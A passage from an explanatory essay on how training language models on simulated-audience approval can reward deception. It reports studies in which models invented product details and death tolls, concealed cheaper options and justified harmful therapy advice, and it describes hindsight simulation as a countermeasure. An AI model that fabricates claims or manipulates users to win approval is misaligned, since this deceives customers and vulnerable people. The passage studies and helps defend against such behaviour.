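| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the material was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama and from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen.

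The paper's best-known figures need qualification. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and the election figures also mix models. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, and in two of GPT-4o's three checks the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's use of invented figures on social media is much stronger evidence, since it roughly tripled in all three checks.

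False claims can't account for most of the audience's approval. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. The audience must mainly have rewarded something else, perhaps style, and the fabrications may be a by-product. Fine-tuning the same models on randomly chosen messages would show whether training on their own writing makes them less accurate even when no audience selects the messages.

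The result also depends on the audience. The first audience consisted of characters with invented biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with lists of traits such as age, education and income, the average gains in approval were larger. Deceptive sales claims still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, but invented figures in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

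In one test, 38 people compared pitches for 49 products. Across 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. This is good evidence that the simulated customers predicted which pitches people would like, but very weak evidence that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6% only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a deceptive claim. The participants also didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover a false claim and return the product. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to punish fabrications, which could reduce the harm. They add that simulated customers will resemble the real audience much more closely if people start leaving their shopping to AI assistants.

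### Asking for the verdict after the consequences

If people reward false claims because they can't see the consequences, a developer can show them the consequences before asking them to judge the claims. Liang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

1. The chatbot, which has the facts about all three machines, talks to a simulated customer, who doesn't.
2. The customer chooses a machine or leaves without buying.
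3. A *world model*, a language model that predicts consequences, generates the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said. For example, the racks turn out to be fixed.
4. The customer learns the outcome and then compares the chatbot with one from another store.
5. Training makes replies like the preferred chatbot's more likely.

In simplified notation, let *s* be the facts about the machines, *a* the customer's purchase and U(s, a) how much good it does them. An immediate verdict and a hindsight verdict then estimate different averages:

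V_immediate = E[U(s, a)], with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

V_hindsight = E[U(s, a)], with *s* drawn from the world model

The chatbot can raise the first just by making the customer more optimistic, but to raise the second it has to change what the customer buys.

Liang and colleagues set utility at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, utility is the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the $950 dishwasher scores 770/950, or 0.81. In simulation, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on immediate verdicts reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a utility of −0.71. Training on verdicts given with hindsight produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18.

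They then tested two versions of Llama 3 with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, chose which questions to ask, and read replies the chatbots had generated in advance.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
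| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A customer survey at the end of the chat would have shown the two chatbots to be equally good. The difference between them was large after participants learned the outcome, though the participants had no money at stake.

Inaccuracy in the simulator doesn't seem to explain the first chatbot's failure. In a separate test, 30 people in each of ten scenarios talked to two stores' chatbots and said which store they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, a simulator that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. But the evidence suggests that the simulated customers were misled in much the same way as people.

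### The simulated future can be wrong too

A hindsight verdict depends on an outcome predicted by a world model, which is another possible source of error. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the $584 dishwasher has adjustable racks, the chatbot can still earn reward by steering customers towards it.

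The researchers tested a weaker world model by replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the 7-billion-parameter one they were training. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. But it is easy to predict that fixed racks will disappoint a customer who needs adjustable ones. It is much harder to simulate how a year of encouragement would affect a gambler, and developers have few records to check the prediction against.

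Some harm also arrives after the simulation stops. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward per step varies over a range of 1. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two agents by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It assumes that the simulated steps are correct. A longer simulation captures more of the delayed harm but also lets more prediction error build up.

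Hindsight judgments also don't account for information the developer doesn't reveal. The chatbot that concealed the $770 dishwasher had learned from the hindsight judgments of customers who were told only about the machine they had bought. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing all the information, which brought ratings and utility closer together in simulation.

### Should a simulated principal react or judge?

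A developer has to choose whether a simulated principal should copy people's reactions or the judgements they would make if they were better informed.

Simulated reactions are easier to check than simulated informed judgments, because companies have records of what people typed, bought and rated, but hardly any of what those people would have thought with all the facts. Agents also need practice with customers who misread the fare rules or stop reading halfway through an explanation, and they won't get it from a simulated customer who already knows the rules. There is also a case for respecting people's choices. A customer who pays $180 more for a dishwasher because it looks nicer hasn't made a mistake. To simulate an informed customer, someone has to decide which facts the customer knows and how much weight each deserves, and the developer can end up deciding what customers ought to want.

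The argument for training on informed judgement is that a reactive principal rewards whatever works on people, including false confirmations and encouragement aimed at the susceptible. People's later verdicts also support using informed judgement, since most buyers regretted following the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts. They had wanted a suitable product more than a pleasant conversation.

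A simulator can combine realistic weaknesses with better-informed judgment, because one part can write the user's messages while another judges the interaction. In hindsight simulation, the simulated customer talks to the agent and buys without knowing the facts, then judges the interaction after learning more. The agent still meets customers who are easy to mislead, but it gets less reward for misleading them.

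That arrangement needs a check on the agent's honesty as well as on the outcome, because a lie that steers a customer to a good dishwasher would still earn a good rating in hindsight. Excusing well-meant deception in the reward would be dangerous. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Later approval can also be misleading if the agent has changed what the person wants.

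Developers can test an informed principal by telling some real users what the agent knew and what happened afterwards, then asking for their verdict again. This takes a few minutes when the advice was about a dishwasher, but when it was about gambling, developers may have to wait months before the second verdict means much.
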